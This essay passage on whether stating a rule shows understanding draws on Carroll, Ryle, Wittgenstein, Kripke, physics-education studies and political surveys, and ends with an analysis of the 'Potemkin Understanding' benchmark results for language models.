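The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not yet C, the hypothetical statement that if A and B are true then Z must be true. It challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does once he has written C in his notebook, but it still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise points out that this is another hypothetical statement, which he should write down as D. Some months later Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

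Unlike the man with the mule, the Tortoise has considered all its premises together, and it accepts each statement Achilles adds that the conclusion follows from them. Achilles goes wrong at the start by treating the step from A and B to Z as one more thing for the Tortoise to believe. Each statement he adds is another premise, and the Tortoise must still draw the conclusion from the longer list. A person still has to make the inference, however many principles of inference they accept.

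The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle built a general theory on this point. His *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) retells Carroll's story with a dull pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher supplies the missing hypothetical statement, and the pupil recites it but still cannot see the connection. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference is being able to move from some facts to others, rather than having an extra piece of information, and that people show this ability by making valid inferences and catching bad ones.

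In Ryle's other example, a clever opponent teaches a stupid chess-player every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The player memorises them and can recite them on demand, but he may still play stupidly. One objection is that he didn't really know the maxims, or didn't have them in mind during the game. Ryle answers that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it, and that even if he did, he might not see that it was the right one or how to use it.

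The examples rest on a regress argument about intelligence in general. Suppose people act intelligently only when they have first considered a suitable maxim. They can also consider a maxim intelligently or stupidly, so they would first have to consider how to consider it, and so on. Ryle compares this to a world in which all money is borrowed, where nobody could get a loan because nobody had any money to begin with. He makes the same objection to Aristotle's view that action results from a *practical syllogism*, an argument from a general maxim and a particular fact to a conclusion about what to do. A person can carry out the syllogism well or badly, so it can't explain what it is to act well.

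Ryle applies the point to knowledge of facts as well as to skills such as chess. Someone may have memorised a table that gives the distance from Oxford to Henley. If they learn how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley but cannot work out how far it is from Oxford, Ryle would say that they no longer know the Oxford–Henley distance in any useful sense. He calls this the museum-possession of knowledge, as opposed to workshop-possession. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, finds the same idea in Ryle's later work, where knowing a fact is a capacity to act or react in the light of it. In that sense of "know", someone who cannot use a rule does not know it. But a listener can't tell from hearing the rule recited which kind of possession the speaker has.

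Ryle also separates knowing how to behave from knowing how to advise. A person might give good advice without knowing how to behave, because advising takes skills of its own, such as describing a practice well in general terms. A person who behaves well may lack those skills.

The chess-player is imaginary, so the example shows that the combination is conceivable, not that it is common. A real person who had memorised that much chess advice would probably have improved a little. Ryle is also too hard on rules. He calls them "banisters for toddlers", useful to people who are still learning, and says that people who often appeal to principles show that they don't know how to act. But a judge who meets a new kind of contract looks up the principles, and would be a worse judge if he didn't. Ryle partly accepts this when he says that a conscientious person who is puzzled may go back to maxims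 for a while.

### The pupil who writes 1004

Kant had made an exception for mathematics, which he thought could specify in advance the cases that its rules apply to. The best-known example of someone who goes wrong with a rule comes from elementary arithmetic. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagines a pupil who has learned to write out number series on command. At the order "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and his teacher has given him exercises and tests up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to go on, and he writes

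1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

The teacher tells him to look at what he has done. The pupil doesn't understand the complaint. He says that he thought this was how he was meant to do it, and that he went on in the same way as before. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally take the order in the way that other people would take an order to add 2 as far as 1000, then 4 as far as 2000, then 6 as far as 3000, with the step growing by 2 at each new thousand. In symbols, where the teacher meant *f*(*n*) = *n* + 2 for every *n*, the pupil follows

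*g*(*n*) = *n* + 2 for *n* < 1000,
*g*(*n*) = *n* + 4 for 1000 ≤ *n* < 2000,
*g*(*n*) = *n* + 6 for 2000 ≤ *n* < 3000,

and so on. The two functions agree on every exercise the pupil has done, so his perfect marks support *g* as well as *f*. If the teacher asks what the rule is, the pupil will say "add 2", which is the correct answer. The man with the mule would probably slap his forehead if someone reminded him that it was a mule. Reminding the pupil of the rule does no good, because he thinks he is following it.

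The teacher may say that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein accepts this only in the sense that the teacher would have answered "1002" if someone had asked him. The teacher did not think of that step when he gave the order, and he certainly did not think of the step from 1866 to 1868 and infinitely many others. Nor does it help to say that he meant the pupil to write the next number but one each time. That restates the rule, and the disagreement is about what the rule requires after 1000.

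An interpretation of the order would not be enough to tell the pupil how to apply it. Wittgenstein uses "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another, and the new expression has to be applied too. If people had only interpretations to go on, they could always find one on which writing 1004 accords with "+2" and another on which it conflicts, so it would make no sense to speak of following or breaking the rule. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that people show it in what they do from case to case. They follow a signpost because they were trained to and because there is a settled custom of using signposts. They will eventually say "This is simply what I do" if someone keeps asking them for reasons.

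This repeats the regress argument's conclusion and adds that the unguided step is a trained response within a shared practice. Wittgenstein does not think this makes the step insecure. A doubt can be possible without anyone having it, and mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has added 2 correctly. But someone can think they are following a rule without following it, as the pupil does.

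The American philosopher Saul Kripke described a more alarming problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you answer 125 when someone asks you for 68 + 57. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, where *x* quus *y* is the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and is otherwise 5. In that case, you should have answered 5 to be consistent with what you meant. The sceptic challenges you to find any fact about yourself that rules this out. Your past answers fit both functions. Any instructions you gave yourself used words, such as "count", that the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way. You may have been disposed to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, so being disposed to give an answer does not make it correct.

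Wittgenstein's teacher had no doubt about what he meant and only wanted to know why the pupil did something else. Kripke extends the problem to the teacher, and to each person's own past. In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about a person taken alone makes it true that she means addition. Other people may say that she means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough.

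Critics of Kripke's reading object that Wittgenstein attributes the paradox to a misunderstanding, the assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. The text supports them, since Wittgenstein says this immediately after stating the paradox. Kripke's argument remains hard to answer in its own right. But even if it fails, and there is a fact about which function the pupil has in mind, the teacher can't identify that function from the words "add 2" or from any finite list of correct answers.

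### Whether knowing how is knowing facts

Ryle called his opponents intellectualists. They hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing *that* something is so. Ryle's view prevailed for decades, until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* lays out one version of Ryle's regress and their answer to it. The regress has three premises:

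- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
- Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- Anyone who uses their knowledge of a proposition must contemplate the proposition.

Three premises together imply that nobody could ever do anything: knowing how to do something is knowing a proposition, doing something uses knowledge of how to do it, and using knowledge of a proposition requires contemplating that proposition. Contemplating a proposition is also something people do, so it requires contemplating another proposition, and so on without end. Ryle's followers reject the first premise, and Stanley and Williamson reject the others.

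They argue that the second premise is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. People often contemplate things unintentionally. A driver who brakes at a red light may contemplate the fact that the light is red without having decided to, so the regress stops there. The third premise is also doubtful. Carl Ginet had pointed out in 1975 that people leaving a room show that they know turning the knob opens the door simply by turning it, without putting anything into words.

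These replies defeat the version about contemplation. In *Against Intellectualism*, Noë (2005) also declines to defend that version, but suggests that a similar regress argument succeeds. One candidate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Brian Weatherson, is closer to the example of the stupid chess-player. Applying the appropriate maxim to a situation, rather than another maxim, can be an intelligent performance even if nobody does it on purpose. If all intelligent performances use knowledge of how to do them, and all such knowledge is knowledge of facts, then someone must also apply those facts intelligently.

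An intellectualist can reply that a performance may be *evidence* of knowledge even if that knowledge did not guide it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This stops the regress, but it concedes that a person may pick the right maxim without being guided by knowledge of any fact, which is most of what Ryle wanted to show.

Intellectualists also have to explain why knowing the relevant fact so often fails to produce the skill. In the simplest form of their theory, knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of moving is a way to swim. A learner can know this because an instructor points to someone in the pool and truly says, "That is a way in which you could swim", yet still be unable to swim. The usual reply is that the learner knows the fact only by observation, whereas a swimmer knows it under a *practical mode of presentation*, in a form ready for use. Glick (2015),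 in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this does not solve the problem, and other critics complain that the phrase is just another name for knowing how.

Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can execute. Similarly, a person represents a task practically by breaking it into parts they can already carry out. This is probably the clearest account the intellectualists have. It also ends in operations that the person or machine performs without further instructions, as the regress argument requires.

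The two sides therefore agree that the drowning learner lacks something that hearing and believing a true sentence did not supply, but they disagree about what to call it. Stanley's answer to Carroll's regress does not change this. He suggests that a pupil who accepts "if *p* then *q*" and *p*, but won't infer *q*, does not really understand "if". This depends on a disputed theory of meaning, which Williamson himself has criticised. If Stanley is right, the pupil recited the statement without ever grasping it, and the teacher could find that out only by watching him fail to infer *q*.

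### What stating a rule is worth

A rule may still help a good deal in deciding a case, even if it cannot decide the case alone. For example, the FTC's definition of an immediate relative includes siblings. A business must still judge whether a reviewer is the owner's sibling, but nearly everyone can do that, whereas people could argue for a long time about who counts as close family. The definition replaces a hard judgement with an easy one. Because of the regress, some judgement always remains, and a good drafter tries to make it one that readers will get right.

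Rules can also serve as reminders, like the friend's remark about the silver in Leibniz's example. A neighbour who says "but mules are sterile, and that's a mule" will probably correct the man's mistake, because the man just hadn't thought of it.

Stating a rule and applying it are separate acts, whether for a person, a court or a language model, and only experience can show how reliably those who state a rule also apply it correctly. Wittgenstein discusses a man trying to continue a series of numbers who thinks of a formula and says "Now I know how to go on". He is entitled to say this because he has learned algebra and used such formulas before, and people with that background who think of the formula can usually continue the series. If someone had learned the same formula as a nonsense rhyme, reciting it would be very little evidence that he could continue the series. Wittgenstein calls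 the man's remark a signal, and says that we judge whether he was right to give it by what he goes on to do.

How much we can infer from a learner's statement of a rule depends on the learner's history. A teacher who has watched hundreds of children learn to add knows roughly what it means when a child says "add 2". But that experience is of children, so the teacher would need new evidence before relying on the same words from a learner trained very differently.

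Asking the pupil more questions about the rule only partly substitutes for testing him on cases. If the teacher asks what "add 2" means, the pupil may reply that you skip a number and write the next, and then write 1004 after 1000. Such questions can expose a misunderstanding, but even a pupil who answers correctly still has to apply his answer. The teacher had already tested him on cases up to 1000 and found nothing wrong. He had no reason to distrust the pupil, since children who get that far nearly always go on to 1002. He could have found the problem by setting one exercise beyond the range he had taught.

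## What general rules add to understanding, and what people do with them

The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 had already given hundreds of correct answers. Whether he ever understood "add 2" depends on what understanding is, and Chen and colleagues sort the main accounts into two families. On a *model-based* account, a person or machine understands something because of what it has inside, such as a representation of how the parts of the thing depend on each other. On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in what the person or machine can do, such as predicting, explaining or recognising instances. On a model-based account, one can say that the pupil never understood the order, because he had the wrong function in his head. On an ability-based account, he never understood it if the ability in question is adding 2 to any number, but he did if it is only adding 2 to numbers below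 1000.

### The table and the formula

The accounts differ more clearly on the two programs that predict how far an object falls, the table that scored 83% and the formula, *d* = ½*gt*², that scored 76%. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all the facts about these programs. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of understanding, so the table understands falling bodies better. Dr Decode treats the score as only indirect evidence of understanding and prefers the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time, whereas the table only lists some of the results.

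An ability-based account does not have to favor the table. If the ability that matters is handling new cases, the test should include times that are missing from the table, and only the formula gives answers for those. Researchers who build benchmarks already think this way to some extent. They credit a model with an ability that extends beyond the test questions, and they often deliberately write questions unlike anything it has probably seen.

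Defenders of the model-based account have to say which internal features count and how to detect them, while defenders of the ability-based account have to say how wide an ability the evidence supports. For example, if a formula predicts well in a vacuum, they have to say whether it understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. A system can also perform well with a bad model. Chen and colleagues mention a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

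Some philosophers also require that understanding come from contact with the thing understood. This slightly strengthens the case for the table, since its entries come from real falls through air, but saying that it understands gravity would still be generous. Others require conscious experience, which gives no obvious way to choose between the programs.

None of these accounts equates understanding a rule with being able to state it. Stating the rule is one performance among many on an ability-based account, and some evidence about an internal model on a model-based account.

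### What a rule can contribute

The formula covers unmeasured times, and if you change *g* from 9.8 to 1.6 metres per second squared, it also predicts falls on the Moon, where a table of measurements from Earth is useless.

Predictions of that kind are also part of explaining why things fall as they do. The philosopher James Woodward holds that "grasping" how something works means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. More basic principles let people answer more of these questions. Physicists can derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's laws, and on one model-based view, a model that includes Newton's laws is therefore deeper than one that includes only Kepler's.

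A rule can expose mistakes too. Suppose the table gives 54 metres for an object that falls from rest for three seconds. The formula gives ½ × 9.8 × 3² = 44.1 metres. Air resistance would make the distance shorter, so somebody has probably misread a digit. An entry of 40 metres would not be suspicious. A user needs to know what the formula leaves out to tell these cases apart.

Finally, a teacher can write the formula on a board in a few seconds, which is roughly the advantage Mill saw in general propositions. But pupils get these benefits only if they use the formula correctly. A pupil who forgets to square the time will get 14.7 metres for three seconds and be worse off than one with the table. Psychologists and physics teachers have spent decades measuring how often people who have learned a rule manage to use it.

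### Students who can state Newton's third law

When two bodies push on each other, the two forces are equal in size and opposite in direction. This is Newton's third law, which many people know as "for every action there is an equal and opposite reaction". In 1992 the physicists David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that offers the Newtonian answer alongside several common-sense ones. Its questions use everyday language and need no calculation. In one, a large truck collides head-on with a small car, and students compare the forces the vehicles exert on each other. The forces are equal, but the truck can seem to exert the greater one because the car fares much worse. The car does so because the same force changes the motion of a lighter body more.

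Hestenes reported in 1998 that nearly 80% of students could state the third law at the beginning of an introductory university course, while fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end, as measured by the inventory. Full understanding is a demanding standard, since the test has several questions on this law and a student could slip on one of them, but the gap is still very large. It seems to come mostly from not understanding the law, rather than from failing to notice that it applies, because the truck question is openly about the forces that two bodies exert on each other. Students can state the law without having learned that the forces are still equal when one body is much heavier.

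Teaching can narrow the gap. Richard Hake collected results in 1998 from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who had taken the inventory or a similar earlier test. To compare classes with different starting points, he divided each class's improvement by the largest improvement it could have made:

gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before).

A class that goes from 40% to 54% has made 14 of the 60 points it could have gained, which is a gain of about 0.23. That was also the average gain in the 14 courses with traditional teaching, mostly lectures. In the 48 courses where students spent much of the time working on questions and getting immediate feedback, the average was 0.48. Both kinds of course covered Newton's laws, so the extra practice on cases is a likely reason for the difference. Hake did not assign teaching methods at random, and teachers with good results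 had more reason to send them in. But in 2016 Joshua Von Korff and colleagues pooled published results for about 50,000 students and also found larger gains with interactive teaching.

Researchers have argued more about what the test measures. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller analysed students' answers in 1995 and found that the questions did not group by the concepts the test's designers had listed. They suspected that the test partly measures scattered bits of knowledge and familiarity with particular situations. Hestenes and his colleague Ibrahim Halloun replied that students who do not yet have Newton's concepts can be expected to answer inconsistently. On either interpretation, a student's answer about one collision is a poor guide to their answer about the next, even if they can recite the law.

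### Seeing which principle a problem needs

Most textbook problems do not name the law needed to solve them. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) tested whether people can identify that law. They asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just completed a semester of mechanics to group 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The participants had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the solutions first.

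The two groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but sorted the problems very differently. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the doctoral students grouped two problems that looked nothing alike but were both about conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because they had to work out something not on the card.

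The undergraduates had just taken a course on these laws, and some could use the right words. In a follow-up, one of them put two problems in a pile called "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, though solving them required conservation of momentum. Chi and colleagues then gave two experts and two novices three minutes each to say everything they could about various types of problem. On inclined planes, one novice talked fluently about angles, masses and friction, and mentioned conservation of energy at the end. One expert started with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and added the conditions under which each applies.

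One of their problems shows how a person can go wrong using only true laws. A block of mass *M* falls from a height *h* onto a spring of stiffness *k*, and the question is how far the spring will be compressed at most. An expert noticed that the situation had a clear before and after and that no energy was lost, and so equated the energy at the top with the energy in the spring at the bottom. If *d* is the compression, this gives

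*Mg*(*h* + *d*) = ½*kd*².

A novice set the force of gravity, *Mg*, equal to the force of the spring, *kd*, because both were forces. Suppose the block has a mass of 1 kg and falls 0.4 metres before reaching the spring, *k* is 100 newtons per metre, and *g* is rounded to 10. The energy equation gives a maximum compression of 0.4 metres, while the novice's equation gives 0.1. The forces balance at 0.1 metres, but the block is still moving down at that point.

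Chi and colleagues tested whether the novices were overlooking important words by asking eight novices and eight experts to circle the words that helped them judge how difficult a problem was. The novices circled nearly all the words that the experts did. The experts also inferred things the problem did not state, such as that no outside force was acting.

This became one of the best-known experiments on expertise, but its result is hard to reproduce. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, report from an informal survey of researchers that most attempts fail and that the failures go unpublished. In their own experiment, 18 professors and 23 students sorted 50 problems. Most of the variation came from a difference in sorting style between "stackers" and "spreaders", as they call them, and this difference was independent of expertise.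 They also describe a study in which Veldhuis tested 94 beginners and 20 professors with four sets of problems. The two sets modelled on ordinary textbook problems gave no clear result. Veldhuis had designed the other two so that each problem combined a single principle with a single surface feature. The professors sorted these by principle, as expected, but the beginners' behaviour was still more complex than Chi and colleagues had described.

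*Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (Mason and Singh, 2016) is the largest follow-up here. It tested 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors, but could use only seven of the original problems because the rest are lost. None of the eight undergraduates in the original 1981 study used Newton's second law as a category, whereas 22% did in one of Mason and Singh's classes, which was in the less mathematical version of the course. The better introductory students overlapped considerably with the graduate students, whom the original study had counted as experts, and the professors were well ahead of both. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) found that surface similarities interfered with experts' judgements too.

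So there is no sharp line between novices who see only surface features, such as pulleys, and experts who see only principles. But Mason and Singh's results are still discouraging for anyone who expects students to recognise where a principle applies. The students' courses had covered all the relevant concepts, yet those in the calculus-based course placed only 34.4% of the problems in a group based on a suitable principle, and those in the algebra-based course only 18.7%. The scoring was strict, since a problem that needed two principles did not count if the student named only one.

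### The general and the tumour

A student who sorts a problem badly may not know the principle well enough to use it even with help, or may know it but not see that it applies. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, separated these possibilities by giving some people a hint. Participants had to advise a doctor treating a patient with a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The doctor can aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour, but just 8% of one control group thought of this.

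Other participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that a large force would set off the explosives but a small group could pass safely. The general divides the army into small groups and sends one down each road, timed so that they all arrive together.

In one experiment, people memorised this story and two irrelevant ones for what they were told was a memory test, then tried to solve the doctor's problem. When told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 out of 12 people found the solution. Without being told this, 3 out of 15 did, and two of those three gave only part of it and said they had not considered using the stories. The two groups had remembered the general's story equally well and differed only in whether they were told it might be relevant.

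The effect was smaller in another experiment, where people read only the general's story. Of these participants, 43% found the solution without a hint and 76% had found it by the end. Some had spent ten minutes on the tumour problem before reading the story, but they were no more likely than the others to see the connection.

These were small experiments with a single target problem, and the memory test may have encouraged people to store the wording of the story rather than its point, as Gick and Holyoak acknowledge. The two situations are also unusually dissimilar. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and programming often use earlier examples to solve new problems, but do so much less when the examples come from different fields and look different. Still, the pattern is common enough to have a name, "inert knowledge". Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009)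 write in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people usually carry over an earlier solution well once they have it in mind, but often fail to think of it in a new context.

*Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) tested whether people do better when a story like the one about the general comes with a statement of the principle. The statement said that if you need a large force but cannot apply it directly, many smaller forces applied at the same time from different directions may work just as well. Adding it to a single story made little difference, but it helped people who also read a second story, in which a fire chief has neighbours surround a burning shed and throw their buckets of water all at once. In one experiment, 143 students read both stories and described how they were similar. Of those who read the stories without the statement, 28 out of 70 (40%) solved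 the tumour problem before any hint, compared with 45 out of 73 (62%) of those whose stories each ended with it.

FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, which also found that adding the statement clearly helped. But 28 of the 73 students did not use the principle unprompted, even though they had read it twice only minutes earlier, in words general enough to cover rays. The statement also seems to help only alongside the examples. Chen, Yanowitz and Daehler (1995) introduce their experiments with children by observing that an abstract principle on its own often fails to help people solve an analogous problem.

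### Agreement about democracy

Physics problems and the tumour problem have right answers, and people who miss them usually accept the correction. But when people apply a political principle differently, each may think the other is wrong. In 1960 the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg published a survey of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. About 95% to 98% agreed with each of five general principles, for example that public officials should be chosen by majority vote, that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, and that the minority should be free to criticise the majority's decisions.

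Prothro and Grigg then asked about ten more specific statements, such as whether a person should be allowed to make a speech in the city in favour of communism, whether only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum, and whether white people should let a legally elected Black mayor take office. None of the ten reached the 90% level they had set for consensus, and voters split roughly in half on several.

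Suppose 95% of people accept a principle that settles a yes-or-no question, but the whole group splits evenly on the answer. Half of the group is wrong, and at most 5% are people who don't accept the principle, so at least 45% accept it and still answer incorrectly. Among those who accept it, at most 50/95, or about 53%, answer correctly. Knowing that someone accepts the principle would then barely help you predict their answer.

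But this holds only if the principle settles the question. It seems to settle the mayor's case, since refusing office to the winner contradicts choosing officials by majority vote. It also seems to settle the referendum case. The communist's speech is less clear, because someone could believe in free criticism and also believe that a democracy may restrict people who want to abolish it. That may be a bad argument, but a voter who accepts it is weighing two principles against each other and has not necessarily misunderstood either. Agreement with the general principles may also be shallower than it looks, because respectable-sounding statements are easy to agree with.

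Later surveys support both the finding and some of these doubts. In 1964, Herbert McClosky found a similar drop from principles to applications in a national sample, although people active in party politics were more consistent than the general public. In 1976, David Lawrence used national data from 1971 to argue that most people who held tolerant general principles applied them to most of the specific issues he examined, and that earlier researchers had been too pessimistic. The size of the drop evidently depends a good deal on which cases the researcher chooses. The same problem affects questionnaires that ask people and language models about moral principles and cases.

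### Whether a person who can state a principle can use it

People who can state a general principle do not always apply it correctly. Most students fail to do so with Newton's third law, one of the best-known principles in science. It is more defensible to say that the two abilities tend to go together. When Gick and Holyoak had people describe what two stories had in common, the quality of the description strongly predicted whether they would solve the tumour problem. More attentive people may have done both tasks better, but it is also plausible that working out a principle by comparing cases gives people practice in the judgement the next case requires, which reading the principle does not. If so, a principle that someone has worked out is better evidence that they can apply it than one they are quoting, though a tester who hears only the words will often be unable to tell which it is.

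The hint experiments also allow a rough estimate of how often people who could use the story noticed that they should. If the hint only tells people that what they know is relevant, this rate is the success rate without the hint divided by the success rate with it. It is 20/92, or about 0.22, in the experiment with three stories, and 43/76, or about 0.57, in the experiment with one. Both estimates are crude, because the groups were small and a few people would have solved the problem without a story. They are also well below the 0.9 that someone might casually assume, and a test that names the relevant principle would not measure how often people fail to notice it.

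This matters for research on language models because some tests assume that only a person who understands a concept could answer certain questions about it correctly. "State Newton's third law" would be a poor choice for such a question, and the question about the truck and the car would be a better one. Test designers need evidence about how people do on both kinds of question, and they often lack it. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for the mistake of judging machines by an idealised picture of human performance, which is "anthropofabulation".

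The comparison can also favour the machine. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) describes a trial of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking that used 60 multiple-choice questions from old final exams and the 1981 sorting instruction.

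## Models that define a concept correctly and misuse it

Most teachers assume that a pupil who defines a haiku correctly could also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether this assumption holds for language models. Seven models defined 32 concepts and got 94.2% of the definitions right. But they were wrong more than a quarter of the time when judging whether something was an example of a concept they had defined correctly. They also failed about 40% of the tasks that involved writing or altering an example.

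In one case GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it chose "soft". When researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered that it doesn't. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were facades built to look as if there were real villages behind them.

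### Interpretations and keystones

The study starts with a formal account of how examiners can learn so much from so few questions. Take all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of "haiku" and poems that might be haikus, and call this set *X*. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

*f*: *X* → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation is correct; call it *c*. Write *F*<sub>human</sub> for the set of interpretations that people can have and *F*<sub>model</sub> for the set that language models can have.

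People tend to misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, not seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the human misunderstandings. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* that does this:

if *f* is in *F*<sub>human</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

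Suppose, for example, that everyone either knows the 5-7-5 rule, thinks the rule is 5-8-5, or thinks any three-line poem is a haiku. Then asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is enough to identify the people who know the rule, because only they will say no.

Now suppose a model accepts 5-7-5 poems only if they mention an animal. It also rejects the 5-8-5 poem, so it passes, but it will reject a valid haiku about a bus. This model has potemkin understanding because it agrees with *c* on the whole keystone although *f* ≠ *c*. The haiku about the bus is a *potemkin*, a string on which *f* and *c* differ. Similarly, Wittgenstein's pupil passed the exercises up to 1000, which are close to a keystone for ordinary children, with a function that his teacher had never had to consider.

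Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone is a valid test of a model if *F*<sub>model</sub> = *F*<sub>human</sub>. Elsewhere they write that tests designed for people are valid *only* if models misunderstand things as people do, which does not follow. A model might count any poem with an even number of syllables as a haiku. No person makes that mistake, but the test would still catch it, because the 5-8-5 poem has 18 syllables and the model would wrongly accept it. A keystone works for models as long as no mistaken interpretation in *F*<sub>model</sub> agrees with the correct interpretation *c* on every question in *S*. Checking for such an interpretation requires asking questions outside *S*.

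The framework also leaves out slips, because its definition of an interpretation treats every wrong answer as a sign of a wrong interpretation. A person who knows the 5-7-5 rule may still miscount a line, just as Aristotle's man forgot for a moment that mules are sterile. The definition also assumes that a model has one fixed interpretation, although a model can answer the same question differently at different times.

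### The benchmark

The concepts are 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme (a near rhyme); 9 ideas from game theory; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something only because of what one has already invested in it). The keystone for each concept is a single question asking for its definition. The researchers graded all 224 definitions themselves, and the models got about 211 right. For each correct definition, they looked at how the model did on three kinds of task.

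In the classification task, the model had to label each example as a true or false instance of the concept. The researchers used ten examples for each literary technique, half of them false, which they wrote themselves or took from poetry competitions too recent to be in the models' training data. Doctoral students in economics supplied ten examples for each game theory concept. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a given bias, and the majority answer counted as correct.

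In the generation task, the model had to produce an example that met extra conditions, such as a slant rhyme about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity", or a description of a situation that showed two biases but not a third. In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept, for example by filling in a missing part of a haiku, changing the payoffs in a game, or adding a line of dialogue to one of the Reddit posts.

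Every question names the concept, so these are cued cases and do not test recognition.

The table shows Mancoridis and colleagues' results. Their *potemkin rate* is the share of questions that a model answers incorrectly about concepts it has defined correctly, except that they double this share in the classification task. The column after the potemkin rate shows the share without the doubling.

| Model | Classification, potemkin rate | Classification, wrong answers | Generation, wrong answers | Editing, wrong answers |
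|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

### How to read the error rates

The doubling is a *correction for chance*. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets about half of them right, so a raw error rate of 27.5% makes it look more knowledgeable than it is. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, and that a guess is right with probability *g*. Then

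share of wrong answers = (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*).

Dividing the share of wrong answers by 1 − *g* gives 1 − *k*, the share of questions on which the model was guessing. For yes-or-no questions, *g* is ½, so dividing by 1 − *g* means doubling. A model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the other 55% at random would therefore have a rate of 0.55. Misreading that rate as the share of wrong answers would make the models seem worse than chance.

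Only the classification error rate is doubled, so the models failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks, not 20%. Doubling corrects for guessing, and guessing wouldn't produce a correct sonnet half the time. The caption to the published results also mentions scaling only for classification, and the individual rates confirm this. In game theory, each model wrote one example for each of nine concepts. If a model had defined all nine correctly, doubling its error rate would give an even number of ninths, but Llama-3.3's rate is 0.56, or five ninths, and GPT-4o's is 0.78, or seven ninths. Gemini-2.0's rate for editing examples of the 11 biases is 0.09, which is one mistake in 11. Doubling would have made it 0.18.

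The conference version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, which is a misprint. The seven rates printed above it average 0.55, and so does the paper's breakdown by subject.

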